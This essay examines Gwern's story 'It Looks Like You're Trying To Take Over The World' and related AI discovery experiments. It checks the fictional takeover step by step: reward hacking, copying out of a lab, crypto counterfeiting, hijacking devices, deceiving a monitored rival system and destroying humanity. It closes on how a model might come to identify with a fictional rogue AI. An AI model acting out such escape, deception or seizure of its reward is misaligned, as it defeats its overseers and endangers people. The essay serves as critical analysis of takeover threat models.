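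These estimates all assume an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power to consider every program. A real machine has to search, and the number of programs doubles with every bit of length. One participant in an earlier LessWrong argument considered a ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following rays of light, which takes about 64 bytes in its most compact form. If every atom in the observable universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they would test all the programs up to about 45 bytes long, which is still too short to include the ray tracer. No hardware could find a kilobyte-long program for physics by blind search.

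One reply is that an intelligent machine wouldn't search blindly. Once it had recognised a two-dimensional picture, it could try a few million ways of projecting a three-dimensional scene onto a surface, starting with the mathematically natural ones. But people wrote ray tracers after centuries of experience with light, and the machine with the webcam has had none. It also has to recognise the picture first, which is harder because most webcam software compresses the video and removes much of the redundancy that would reveal a raw image's rows and columns.

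### The decoding contests

In the summer of 2022, a LessWrong member tried to settle part of this argument by experiment. The member posted a binary file, with a story about a friend at NASA who had received it from space, and challenged the forum to find a short program that would generate the file. Participants could work together and had two weeks, but they solved it in two days.

The file contained 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each. Participants noticed that certain bytes in every group of eight had similar values, and realised that the groups were floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use to store decimals. The first five were 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. The fourth and fifth are halves of the first and second, and later in the file, many numbers were immediately followed by their negatives.

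One participant worked out the rule from these patterns. The program reads two numbers from the list. If either is larger than 2, ignoring its sign, the program adds half of the first number to the end of the list and moves forward one place. Otherwise it adds three numbers (the product of the pair plus one, their difference, and the negative of that difference) and moves forward two places. The participant's program was 17 lines long and reproduced the file exactly, while a standard zip program had only shrunk it to 59 per cent of its size.

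The result shows that a group of people can recover a short rule from data that look random at first. It is weaker evidence for the claim about the apple. One participant, who had doubted in an earlier thread that anyone could decode an arbitrary file, was disappointed that the encoding was trivial, since those doubts had never extended to trivial formats. The organiser agreed that the puzzle was too easy, adding as a second reason that the file recorded everything the hidden system did, rather than a few measurements of something larger. The solvers needed almost no bridge rules, because the numbers in the file were the system itself. A webcam, by contrast, captures only a partial and noisy view of the world.

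*Challenge*, a harder follow-up, used a program of similar length that took almost ten minutes to run on a laptop. The program did only whole-number arithmetic and logic, so there was no familiar number format to recognise. Its author said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and the discussion that followed contains no solution. The failure is weak evidence, because many people had used up their enthusiasm on the first file. Still, the two puzzles show that a program's length can be a poor guide to how hard it is to work out. Solomonoff induction gives two programs of equal length the same starting weight, but a human solver has to spend time on every test run. In the extreme case, from cryptography, a short program can generate a stream of bits whose pattern no known practical method can find without the key.

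### Rediscovering relativity from the full record

Other researchers have asked whether an AI could repeat Einstein's discovery from what Einstein knew. In an Einstein test, developers train a system only on material from before a famous discovery and see whether it arrives at the same theory or an equivalent one. One detailed version, from May 2026, gives the system a team of experts as research assistants. The system can ask for the result of any experiment that scientists of the period had done or could have done. For an experiment beyond the period's instruments, it can propose its own method, and the experts have to arrange the experiment.

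张 (2026) describes several such attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on coverage in *Nature*. In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity.

Neither passing nor failing this test would settle whether Yudkowsky's sentence is true. By 1911 physicists had Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, careful measurements of the speed of light, decades of unexplained data on Mercury, and Einstein's special theory of relativity. Generations of experimenters had already isolated the variables. Hassabis's model would receive all this in writing and have to find the missing idea, while the machine with the webcam would have to discover that masses exist. The test is closer to the plot of "That Alien Message",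 in which scientists apply their own mathematics and physics to a strange signal.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made one of the first serious attempts in a project called Machina Mirabilis. According to 张, he wanted a model trained on text from before 1900 to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), and Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It usually failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

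The model Hla describes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about a fiftieth as many as GPT-3. Hla started with a base model limited to text from before 1900 and trained it further on physics texts from the same period. His standard base model, a separate one, learned from 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of old text. For *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to train a version to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for certain observations. It scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later version did better. Hla supplies the anomaly in this exercise, so the model only has to reason about it, whereas Einstein also had to notice which facts mattered.

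The date limit was also looser than the project's description suggests. Hla's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, which is presumably why he also built the stricter one. The version in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* was trained on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in 1900 and Hendrik Lorentz published the equations at the centre of special relativity in 1904, so the training data could have covered either. 张 reports that Nick Levine and his colleagues had similar trouble with a model limited to text from before 1931, which sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and libraries introduce errors when they digitise them.

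These models are also small by current standards. *Introducing talkie* presents Levine's model, which has 13 billion parameters and was the largest historical language model its makers knew of. When a model of this size fails to rediscover relativity, the most likely explanation is that it isn't good enough at physics, so we can't conclude anything from its failure about what the historical record contains.

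In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a more basic reason for such failures. He distinguishes abduction, which invents a new explanation, from deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases. He argues that Einstein had too few relevant observations for induction to account for general relativity. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but structurally incapable of abduction. According to the news site The Decoder, he allows that they can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, and that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

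Zahavy and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the fact that Einstein needed very little data. Yudkowsky takes this to show how much a good reasoner can do with a little evidence, while Zahavy takes it to show that discovery cannot be a matter of compressing observations into a short program, the idea behind Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that needs no inventive step because its list of possible explanations is complete from the start, but for any reasoner that has to build its own list, invention is the hard part.

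Zahavy's stronger claim, that language models cannot invent, already looks doubtful. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas from the existing literature.

Mullainathan and his colleagues tested whether a model could infer the law of gravitation from a large number of simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's mechanics. The model produced different, incorrect laws for different systems. It had clean data about the right subject, which the machine with the webcam would not have. But it was not biased strongly enough toward one short law over many local ones, a bias that Solomonoff induction has by definition.

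## How does the AI take over in Gwern's Clippy story, and does the machinery hold up?

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern explains nearly every step with a result from machine-learning research, whereas Yudkowsky does not describe how a real AI would work. Gwern's AI, at first called HQU, escapes, comes to identify itself as Clippy, and uses stolen money and computers to train a far stronger successor, Clippy2. Most of this happens in the first week, which Gwern divides into days.

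### 1 Second and 1 Minute

A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, has submitted a paper on automated machine learning, and a reviewer wants error bars. The researcher starts another run of his system, HQU, and goes out drinking. The run should finish by the next afternoon.

HQU does meta-learning, which is training that makes a system better at learning new tasks. An outer loop assembles programs from basic mathematical operations, tries each one in a large family of randomised games, and keeps and varies those that earn the most reward. In an inner loop, each program learns from what happens within a game. The first programs are gibberish, but after many rounds the search reinvents neural networks and the standard way of training them. Later it finds a rule that lets a network learn continuously while it plays. HQU then carries its weights, the numbers that store what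 a network has learned, from one game to the next. Gwern describes HQU as a descendant of AutoML-Zero, a Google project that evolved simple learning algorithms from similar basic operations.

HQU comes from an evolutionary search that starts with gibberish, unlike the leading models. Since 2022, developers have mostly chosen the network's design and learning rule themselves, trained it on an enormous amount of text, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. HQU also learns from text, web pages and programming tasks, and Gwern was right to expect one general network to absorb work that small specialised models used to do. HQU also reasons in an inner monologue, much as developers now train models to write out their reasoning.

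Nobody reviews the run, because it is too small to require approval. Under the Taipei Entente, a fictional agreement that followed an accident with an earlier AI, a company must give a month's notice and get an ethics board's approval for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the threshold is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold excludes the computing that went into the datasets and older models a run draws on, and the researcher is happy not to raise the issue.

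Real developers passed this threshold long ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times the limit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) puts even the generation of models that included GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵. Companies have trained many models larger than HQU, and none of them took over the internet overnight. Gwern allows for this by writing that a model of HQU's size would normally have little chance of the breakthrough and that HQU was lucky, but the comparison shows how much luck his plot needs.

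HQU's size is harder to reconcile with the threshold. The copy that later escapes takes up 50 terabytes, which is 25 trillion weights at two bytes each. Training an ordinary network takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the whole allowance would cover about 29 billion tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its v3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that model has only 671 billion weights. A network that used a small fraction of its weights at a time could learn from more data with the same compute, but Gwern describes HQU's final design as a stack of plain layers.

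### 1 Hour

HQU gets better at learning, and the search gives more computing power to the most successful candidates. These candidates move on to harder tasks, such as using websites, competing in programming contests, and playing with and against other agents. Then HQU makes some small improvement that compounds. Gwern lists possible causes without choosing between them: HQU may have found a line of code that makes a simple design work, corrected a hidden memory fault, revived an architecture abandoned 30 years earlier, or just had a run of luck.

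Nostalgebraist, a commenter on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, had read many of the papers Gwern cites but could not work out what kind of system HQU was. The commenter asked how many loops there are, which one contains the evolutionary search, and whether a single program or a whole population remembers the long history of tasks. If it is a single program in a single trial, the search would discard that program's picture of the world at the end of the trial and have to build another from scratch.

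In Gwern's story, HQU copies its final weights into the next episode, which answers the last point. The story doesn't specify which candidate's weights survive when thousands compete, but the later plot requires one continuous line of memory in which a belief can develop.

nostalgebraist's best question was about cost. Evolutionary search is wasteful and needs a huge number of trials even for simple problems. If the search tried a million candidates and shared the permitted budget equally, each would get about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 72 minutes on one chip running at a petaflop. And if computers in 20XX are so powerful that each trial can produce a mind able to outwit people, why haven't companies with simpler methods already built one?

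Another dispute was about the story's claim that HQU learns tree search implicitly, in the manner of MuZero. Tree search means examining possible moves, the possible replies to each, and so on. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without being given the rules. A commenter called LGS objected that MuZero's programmers wrote its tree search by hand, so MuZero was no evidence that a network could learn to search by itself.

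nostalgebraist replied that this overlooked how MuZero learns. During training, the hand-written search finds better moves than the network would have chosen, and the training procedure adjusts the network to predict them. A network that learns to do this well might end up running something like a search internally. LGS accepted that it might do so a little, but doubted that this accounted for much of MuZero's strength, and offered a test. If the network could beat humans at Go without the hand-written search, LGS would concede.

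Later work on chess supports part of nostalgebraist's case. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero without search. They found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. In positions where Leela saw a single best line, a simple probe of the network's internal activity could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network handles positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varied greatly between positions.

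So a network can learn to look ahead. It is less clear how much it relies on this, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned habits can override its look-ahead. These findings don't address LGS's test, which was about beating people at Go. The answer matters little to the plot, because Clippy soon has enough machines to run an explicit search.

### 1 Day

At three in the morning, HQU "groks" a set of tasks. Grokking is a kind of phase transition in which a network suddenly changes how it solves a class of problems after a long period with little visible progress. In the standard case, the network first memorises its training examples until it makes no errors on them, and much later starts to solve examples it has never seen. nostalgebraist asked why Gwern had chosen grokking over some other kind of sudden gain, since grokking begins with memorisation.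 The choice is odd because, a few paragraphs earlier, Gwern writes that the designers picked varied tasks so that memorisation would fail.

Whether abilities jump at all depends on what one measures. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Performance rose smoothly with computing power and changed smoothly with board size. Jones had wondered whether it would spike when a network learned some key insight, and acknowledged that Hex's simple rules might be why it didn't.

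Gwern answers that HQU's overall reward is an average over a vast number of tasks, so when HQU solves one class of problems in a new way, the bump in the graph is no bigger than the usual noise. He is right that an average can stay smooth while one ability jumps. But this also means nobody could confirm or refute his premise by looking at the smooth curves developers usually publish.

HQU realizes that it is an agent in a world, and that its reward comes from software it might be able to alter. Researchers in the story had expected this to require a model at least 100 times larger. HQU then reads about a rogue AI called Clippy, begins to suspect that it is Clippy, and leans towards the actions Clippy would take. It also sees that seizing control of its reward would bring a higher score than any task. It knows but doesn't care that people would call this reward hacking, which means exploiting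 how reward is measured instead of doing the intended task.

MoogleBook hasn't properly boxed HQU. There are some barriers, but the company gives it live internet access because an agent that learned only from old copies of websites would be less useful. HQU finds a badly written website, breaks in and copies itself to the server that hosts it without setting off an alarm.

The copying is a bigger job than Gwern makes it sound. Fifty terabytes (4 × 10¹⁴ bits) would take more than four and a half days to copy at a gigabit a second. To finish in the nine hours between three in the morning and noon, HQU needs a steady 12 gigabits a second, and the receiving machine has to keep up. A data centre can supply this, but MoogleBook would have to overlook a very large transfer. Gwern explains this with a joke that the company's staff have forgotten how to count so low.

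The AI, which Gwern now calls Clippy, doesn't know whether anyone has noticed it. If nobody has, its best plan is to hide and prepare for years or decades. If somebody has, its only copy could be gone by morning. It chooses to move fast, which Gwern calls its biggest mistake. The hard takeoff is therefore partly a decision, since the same AI would have chosen a slow takeover if it had known more about its pursuers.

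### Friday and Saturday: money

Clippy spreads itself over several machines and looks for money. It finds a flaw that lets it create coins undetectably in a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars. It increases the supply by more than 20 per cent, sells the new coins before traders work out what has happened, and makes several hundred million dollars.

The cryptocurrency relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement, such as that a payment is valid, without revealing anything else about it. In the story, the flaw is in how the proofs handle floating-point numbers. A cryptography researcher who worked with these proofs daily objected that practical systems express a proof as arithmetic on whole numbers, typically about 256 bits long, and that floating-point numbers don't fit this scheme. The researcher wrote that nobody uses them because a proof that normally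 takes about a second and a few tens of kilobytes might then take minutes or hours and several megabytes.

Gwern replied that cryptocurrency developers do inefficient and foolish things all the time, citing a currency that used ternary numbers instead of binary. He added that inefficiency could be a reason to use floating point if the aim was to make the code obscure. This fits the story, in which the designers turn out to have planted the flaw themselves and Clippy uses it before they do.

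The researcher was right about normal practice, and Gwern never produced a real system of the kind he described. But the plot needs only some flaw that permits counterfeiting, and the researcher supplied a more realistic one, a 2017 vulnerability in the currency Monero. The researcher's main concern was that if Gwern had not checked this detail with an expert, readers had little reason to believe the details about neural networks, which they could not check themselves.

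Clippy next has to turn its money into computing power. Cloud companies verify who their customers are and limit what new accounts can spend, so Clippy uses stolen identities and appears on video calls with an artificial face. One critic thought this was too easy, since large transfers and purchases go through several rounds of checks, some in person. Another reader replied that Clippy could set up a company and hire people to attend the meetings, which would probably work but take longer than a weekend.

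### Sunday: search and a billion devices

By Sunday, Clippy is spending $50 million an hour. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, this would rent nearly 17 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI estimated the world stock in late 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million. The story must therefore be set in an unspecified year with a much larger supply, or Clippy must be paying far more per chip, which is likely for a buyer renting so many at once.

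Slow connections between the rented machines make it hard to train a new model, so Clippy uses them to search through possible plans. Gwern estimates the benefit with Elo ratings, which rank players of games such as chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected score of the stronger player is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Gwern supposes that ten times as much computing power adds about 200 Elo points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to "maybe" 75 per cent (the Elo formula gives 76). Clippy now has over 100 times its original computing power, which by the same rule adds 400 points and gives it a 91 per cent chance of beating its former self. After the next step it has 10,000 times as much, for a total gain of 800 points and a 99 per cent chance.

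Experiments support the general form of the rule. Jones found that in the steep part of the curve, ten times as much training added about 500 rating points in Hex, so Gwern's figure is conservative by comparison. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rose with the logarithm of computing power.

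But those results are mainly about training, and on Sunday Clippy is only adding search to a network it already has. Jones also tested adding search, and found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play, but that for any one network, the benefit of extra search eventually levelled off. Clippy might plateau well before it gained 400 points.

Gwern also applies the ratings to theorem-proving and analysing source code, where there is no opponent. If we treat a problem as an opponent with a fixed rating, a gain of 400 points raises an even chance of solving it to 91 per cent. For a problem rated 1,000 points above Clippy, the same gain raises the chance from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent. Extra search therefore helps most with problems that Clippy could already nearly solve.

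Clippy succeeds by finding a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system in many connected devices, and quietly takes control of about a billion of them. Gwern counts devices with enough computing power, such as those with separate graphics processors, and notes that manufacturers make over 100 million of these a year. At that rate, a billion devices would be up to ten years' production, and nearly all of them would have to be still switched on, online and running the vulnerable software. Most separate graphics processors are in Windows computers, so the real number would probably be much lower.

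Clippy also makes compressed copies that are 1 per cent less capable and 1 per cent of the size, which Gwern says will fit on an ordinary smartphone. One per cent of 50 terabytes is 500 gigabytes, which a phone might have room to store but could not hold in working memory.

The most general objection to this part of the story came from a critic who thought Gwern had imagined a world with only one capable AI. If a general model can find such flaws, the critic argued, thousands of models built to find them would have done so earlier. Criminals would already have taken the easy targets, and defenders would have fixed the rest.

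Other readers disputed both points. General models had already beaten specialised ones at many language tasks, as GPT-2 did in 2019. In computer security, some companies sell the flaws they discover to governments and never report them, so a known flaw can stay unpatched. Finding a flaw also takes less work than repairing every device that has it. But one of these readers conceded that it was hard to believe a single engineer could train Clippy in a world with no comparable models. Only the Taipei rules, which discourage large training runs, make this plausible.

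By the end of 2026, general models had become very good at this work. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, giving it first to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Gwern was right that a general model could lead the field, but so was the critic who said others would have similar abilities, since defenders got early access to this model and several companies have comparable systems.

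### Monday: practice and a rival

Copies of Clippy flood social media. They start quarrels, impersonate people and discredit the researchers who might expose them. Meanwhile Clippy practises on the captured devices, each of which eventually runs one simulated environment at about the speed of real life. Gwern writes that Clippy now learns from up to a billion seconds of simulated experience every second, or 31.7 years.

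The conversion is correct, but the billion seconds run in parallel. If a thousand people each practise the piano for an hour, they total a thousand hours of practice, but each is only as good as one hour can make them. In "That Alien Message", the captives have a serial speed-up, so each discovery can build on all the earlier ones. Clippy's devices can learn individually, but they share discoveries only when they exchange updates, and Gwern says each exchange takes several hours. If it takes four, there are about 18 exchanges between Monday and Thursday.

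Gwern knows this is a bottleneck. Beyond a limit called the critical batch size, adding more data to a single update hardly improves it. Harder and more varied tasks raise the limit, and Clippy has also invented learning methods that take larger steps. But Gwern doesn't estimate how much 18 very large steps can achieve, and "114,077 years an hour" makes the progress sound much faster than it may be.

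A rival called LevAIthan, a government system about 100 times the size of HQU, now becomes active. Its builders have taken safety seriously. They divide each problem among many smaller models, all less capable than a person, that communicate in readable text. To prevent coded messages, they randomly replace some of the models with humans or with older, frozen models. LevAIthan notices odd patterns in markets and social media and eventually tells its overseers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority, so they order a second run to check the first. Clippy destroys LevAIthan with hijacked drones before the second run finishes.

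Gwern explains the delay with Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from faster parts. If a tenth of the work has to wait for humans, making everything else infinitely fast makes the whole only ten times faster. The law is sound, but LevAIthan gave its warning on the same day, and the hours after that were spent getting a second opinion. Managers who had agreed in advance how to respond to such a warning could have acted on it without a faster AI.

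### Tuesday to Thursday: a successor

On Tuesday, Clippy breaks into an experimental supercomputer with 500 terabytes of very fast memory and uses it as a headquarters. Clippy expects the machine to run some problems 1,000 times faster, the only large serial speed-up in the story, but the machine has room for only a few copies at a time. Most of the captured devices start training a successor from scratch.

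The cryptography researcher, who had also written software for supercomputers, thought it absurd that Clippy could run on scattered machines at close to its original speed. The researcher expected it to be about 100,000 times slower, for two reasons. A calculation can run that much faster on a chip designed for it than on a general graphics chip, as happened with Bitcoin mining. And a message crosses a supercomputer in under 100 nanoseconds, but takes tens of milliseconds to get from one cloud data centre to another.

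Gwern answered that graphics chips are already specialised for neural networks, which is why people train on them. Much of Clippy's work consists of separate trials that hardly need to communicate, like the ones volunteers ran at home for the Go program Leela Zero. Researchers who trained a small model on volunteers' computers had measured an overhead of about five times, not thousands. If scattered machines were not good enough, Clippy could steal a supercomputer, since it has to train the large model only once.

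Later experience mostly supports Gwern, provided that developers design the training for slow connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 with the usual method over home internet connections would take 5,000 years, because the machines would spend nearly all that time sending each other updates.

Better methods remove most of the penalty. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a training run that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, when a standard eight-chip machine would have needed over three months. In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. They gave each machine one section of the network, compressed the data passing between sections by a factor of about 100, and let copies of a section differ slightly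 instead of stopping to synchronise them at every step. The run took 40 days and continued even though machines dropped out 607 times. It processed data 63 per cent as efficiently as a conventional cluster of H100s would have, whereas the critic had predicted that efficiency would fall by a factor of 100,000.

These runs are tiny next to Clippy's. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional ones. Clippy2 uses 1,000 times as much as the largest conventional run, so Gwern's scenario needs about a million times as much computing as anyone had shown to work over the internet. With one popular method, going from one machine to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extends this to a sixfold loss at 10,000 machines. At half a billion machines, far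 outside the range anyone has tested, the same rule gives a loss of about fiftyfold, which would shrink Clippy's thousandfold advantage to twentyfold. Clippy also has to keep a billion owners from noticing that their devices are hot and slow, whereas the volunteers in the real runs wanted to take part.

Gwern admits that even the largest network of stolen computers would ordinarily take an exceedingly long time to train a model this large. The successor, Clippy2, is ready by Thursday because Clippy has discovered a better training method that reduces decades of work to days. Gwern promises in his preface that the takeoff will use only known kinds of network and scaling effects, and this method is not one of them. A clever enough AI might find such a method, and so might human researchers. But Clippy2 would not exist that week without it, so at this point the story no longer shows that known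 methods are enough.

Humans connect the thefts, the rented computers and the infected devices on Wednesday, and on Thursday they start to disconnect large parts of the internet. This mainly takes the companies that obey the rules offline and sets off a recession, while Clippy keeps running on what remains. One reader thought that operators could shut down the main exchanges and data centres within minutes. Gwern pointed to Russia's failure to cut off Ukraine, where the army was using satellite internet. The reader replied that Russia didn't control the cities with the data centres and didn't seem to be trying very hard. Ukraine was also not a case of a government turning off its own network in an emergency. A government might do that quickly, but only if people agreed that there was an emergency, and by then Clippy has spent three days preventing such agreement.

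### Friday again: the sums

After Clippy2 arrives, Gwern pauses to calculate how large it is. Most of the figures in the second half of the story work out.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At one reply a second, a copy can keep 3,600 people waiting an hour each | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | Correct |
| In a week, Clippy uses about 100,000 times HQU's computing | 500 million devices × 7 days, against 4,096 chips × 8 devices per chip × 1 day, is about 107,000 | Correct, but Clippy has held the devices for only about five days, which gives 76,000 |
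| This is 1,000 times the largest earlier run | LevAIthan is 100 times HQU | Correct |
| Tasks now cost a fifth of what they did | 16 doublings of total computing, each of which cuts costs by 10 per cent: 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 | Correct |
| Clippy2 is about "7× smarter" | The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, but the base-10 logarithm is 3 | Arbitrary |
| Clippy accounts for 90 per cent of all computing spent on the largest runs | See below | Too low |

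Gwern gives a formula for the last figure. If a quantity grows k-fold in every period, the latest period accounts for (k − 1)/k of the total. That share is half when k is 2, 90 per cent when k is 10, and 99.9 per cent when k is 1,000.

The formula doesn't quite fit, because computing had been growing slowly until Clippy appeared, but a direct count gives nearly the same answer. If the largest human run counts as 1, the record before it as 1/2, the one before that as 1/4, and so on, the human total is 2. Clippy adds 1,000, which is 99.8 per cent of 1,002. The stated 90 per cent would be right if humans had used as much computing as 111 runs the size of LevAIthan, but the story describes LevAIthan as the largest ever built. Gwern's mistake understates Clippy's dominance.

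His assumption about normal growth matters more. He assumes that AI takes a constant share of a computing supply that follows Moore's law, so the computing used in record runs doubles every 18 months, or grows 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI puts the real rate at about five times a year, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. Growing five times a year means growing about 11 times in 18 months, and the formula gives 91 per cent for k = 11. At that pace, human developers working without Clippy would use, in any 18-month period, about nine-tenths of all the computing spent on record runs up to the end of that period.

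A thousandfold increase would take 15 years at Gwern's rate and a little over four at the actual rate. If HQU came close to the reporting threshold, then LevAIthan, the largest and most dangerous model of its time, was slightly smaller than Grok 4. On the current trend, developers would train a model the size of Clippy2 in about 2029. People would then have four years to adapt to a change that takes a week in Gwern's story.

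Gwern's Clippy2 matches the best humans at almost everything and surpasses them at most things. The Clippy2s pity their predecessor, which could not solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions each with a million-dollar prize. It was good only for basic security research and finding obvious bugs.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By Alpöge's account, he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer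 checks every step. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that the community certified the proof as correct the next day. By Gwern's measure, then, real AI has passed the first Clippy in mathematics, although no AI has done what the first Clippy did to the world's computers.

The story ranks abilities on a single scale, with breaking into a billion devices near the bottom and prize mathematics near the top. Real AI reached prize mathematics first. A proof can be checked at every step, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, whereas Clippy has to succeed against banks, cloud companies and security teams that react to its mistakes. Claude's proof is good evidence that AI can reach Clippy2's level of mathematical reasoning, but it doesn't test whether an AI would want to escape or could do so while its developers were watching.

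### 1 Month to 1 Century

The Clippy2s copy themselves across the captured devices, move to safer hardware and start to build their own. They also design tiny machines that destroy humanity. In the few lines of "1 Month", Clippy's computers on Earth are now safe, but it can't be completely certain that nobody lives among the stars, so the remaining long-range missiles launch. The last three headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have no text under them.

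## Can reading about a rogue AI make a model act like one?

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI called HQU goes wrong because of something it reads. During training, HQU is asked to continue a scrap of an old website, a dialogue with Clippy, an evil AI that does its job well at first and later turns to some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. MoogleBook, the company training HQU, censors the training data with a secret list of politically sensitive terms, but the dialogue gets through because "paperclip" isn't on the list.

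To predict Clippy's next words, HQU has to model what Clippy wants and knows, and it finds that Clippy's situation matches its own. HQU remembers a long series of random tasks, with a few ad hoc corrections for unsafe actions, and an evil AI in training would remember the same. HQU puts the probability that it is Clippy at only 0.001 per cent because the dialogue is fiction, but it doesn't rule the idea out because people sometimes write fiction about real things. The idea persists into later episodes because it improves HQU's predictions.

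In another session, HQU reads a review of a game about paperclips and plays the role of Clippy. It gets as far as imagining the ending, where Clippy controls the world's computers and sets its own reward as high as it likes. HQU estimates that this reward would be far higher than any its tasks have given, and it begins to favour actions Clippy would take, such as learning to break into computers. When it notices this, it counts the change as further evidence that it is Clippy and raises the probability to 0.1 per cent.

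### The arithmetic of "I am Clippy"

The update is easiest to follow in odds. Bayes's rule gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if HQU is Clippy, divided by its probability if HQU is not. A probability of 0.001 per cent means odds of 1 to 99,999, and 0.1 per cent means odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 99,999 / 999, or about 100.

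HQU's behaviour as a whole must be 100 times as probable for Clippy as for any other AI. If each suspicious act is twice as probable for Clippy, seven acts are enough, since 2⁷ is 128. If each is 10 per cent more probable, it takes 49 acts.

Gwern adds that the probability is rising by "1 log odds per wallclock hour" but doesn't give the base of the logarithm. HQU would need almost seven more hours to reach even odds with natural logarithms, or three with base 10. It may well break out while it still thinks it is probably something else. The break-in would then convince it otherwise, because HQU reasons that a safe AI would never do such a thing.

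The arithmetic is correct, but HQU's leaning towards hacking is doubtful evidence that it is Clippy. HQU leans that way because its reward estimates are higher for hacking, and they would be whether or not it is Clippy. A reasoner that knew why it had acted would give the act the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. The loop works only if HQU treats its own behaviour as if it were someone else's. Language models do something similar. They predict each word from all the text so far, including their own, so a reply that starts in a villain's voice is more likely to continue in it.

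### A role and a prize

Gwern combines two mechanisms that could each occur without the other. In role identification, which comes from learning to predict text, a model treats a character it has read about as a description of itself. The other mechanism comes from maximising reward. HQU multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous reward and acts on the result. Philosophers call such a gamble Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the price.

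With a 0.001 per cent chance, the gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 100,000 times what HQU gives up by trying for it. With a 0.1 per cent chance, the prize need only be more than 1,000 times what HQU gives up. The more HQU identifies with Clippy, the better the gamble looks.

But HQU's chance of seizing its reward depends on its own skill and MoogleBook's security, not on whether it is "really" Clippy. A system that only maximised reward could arrive at the same plan without reading any fiction, and one that only imitated characters could act like Clippy without any reward.

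### Messages to future models

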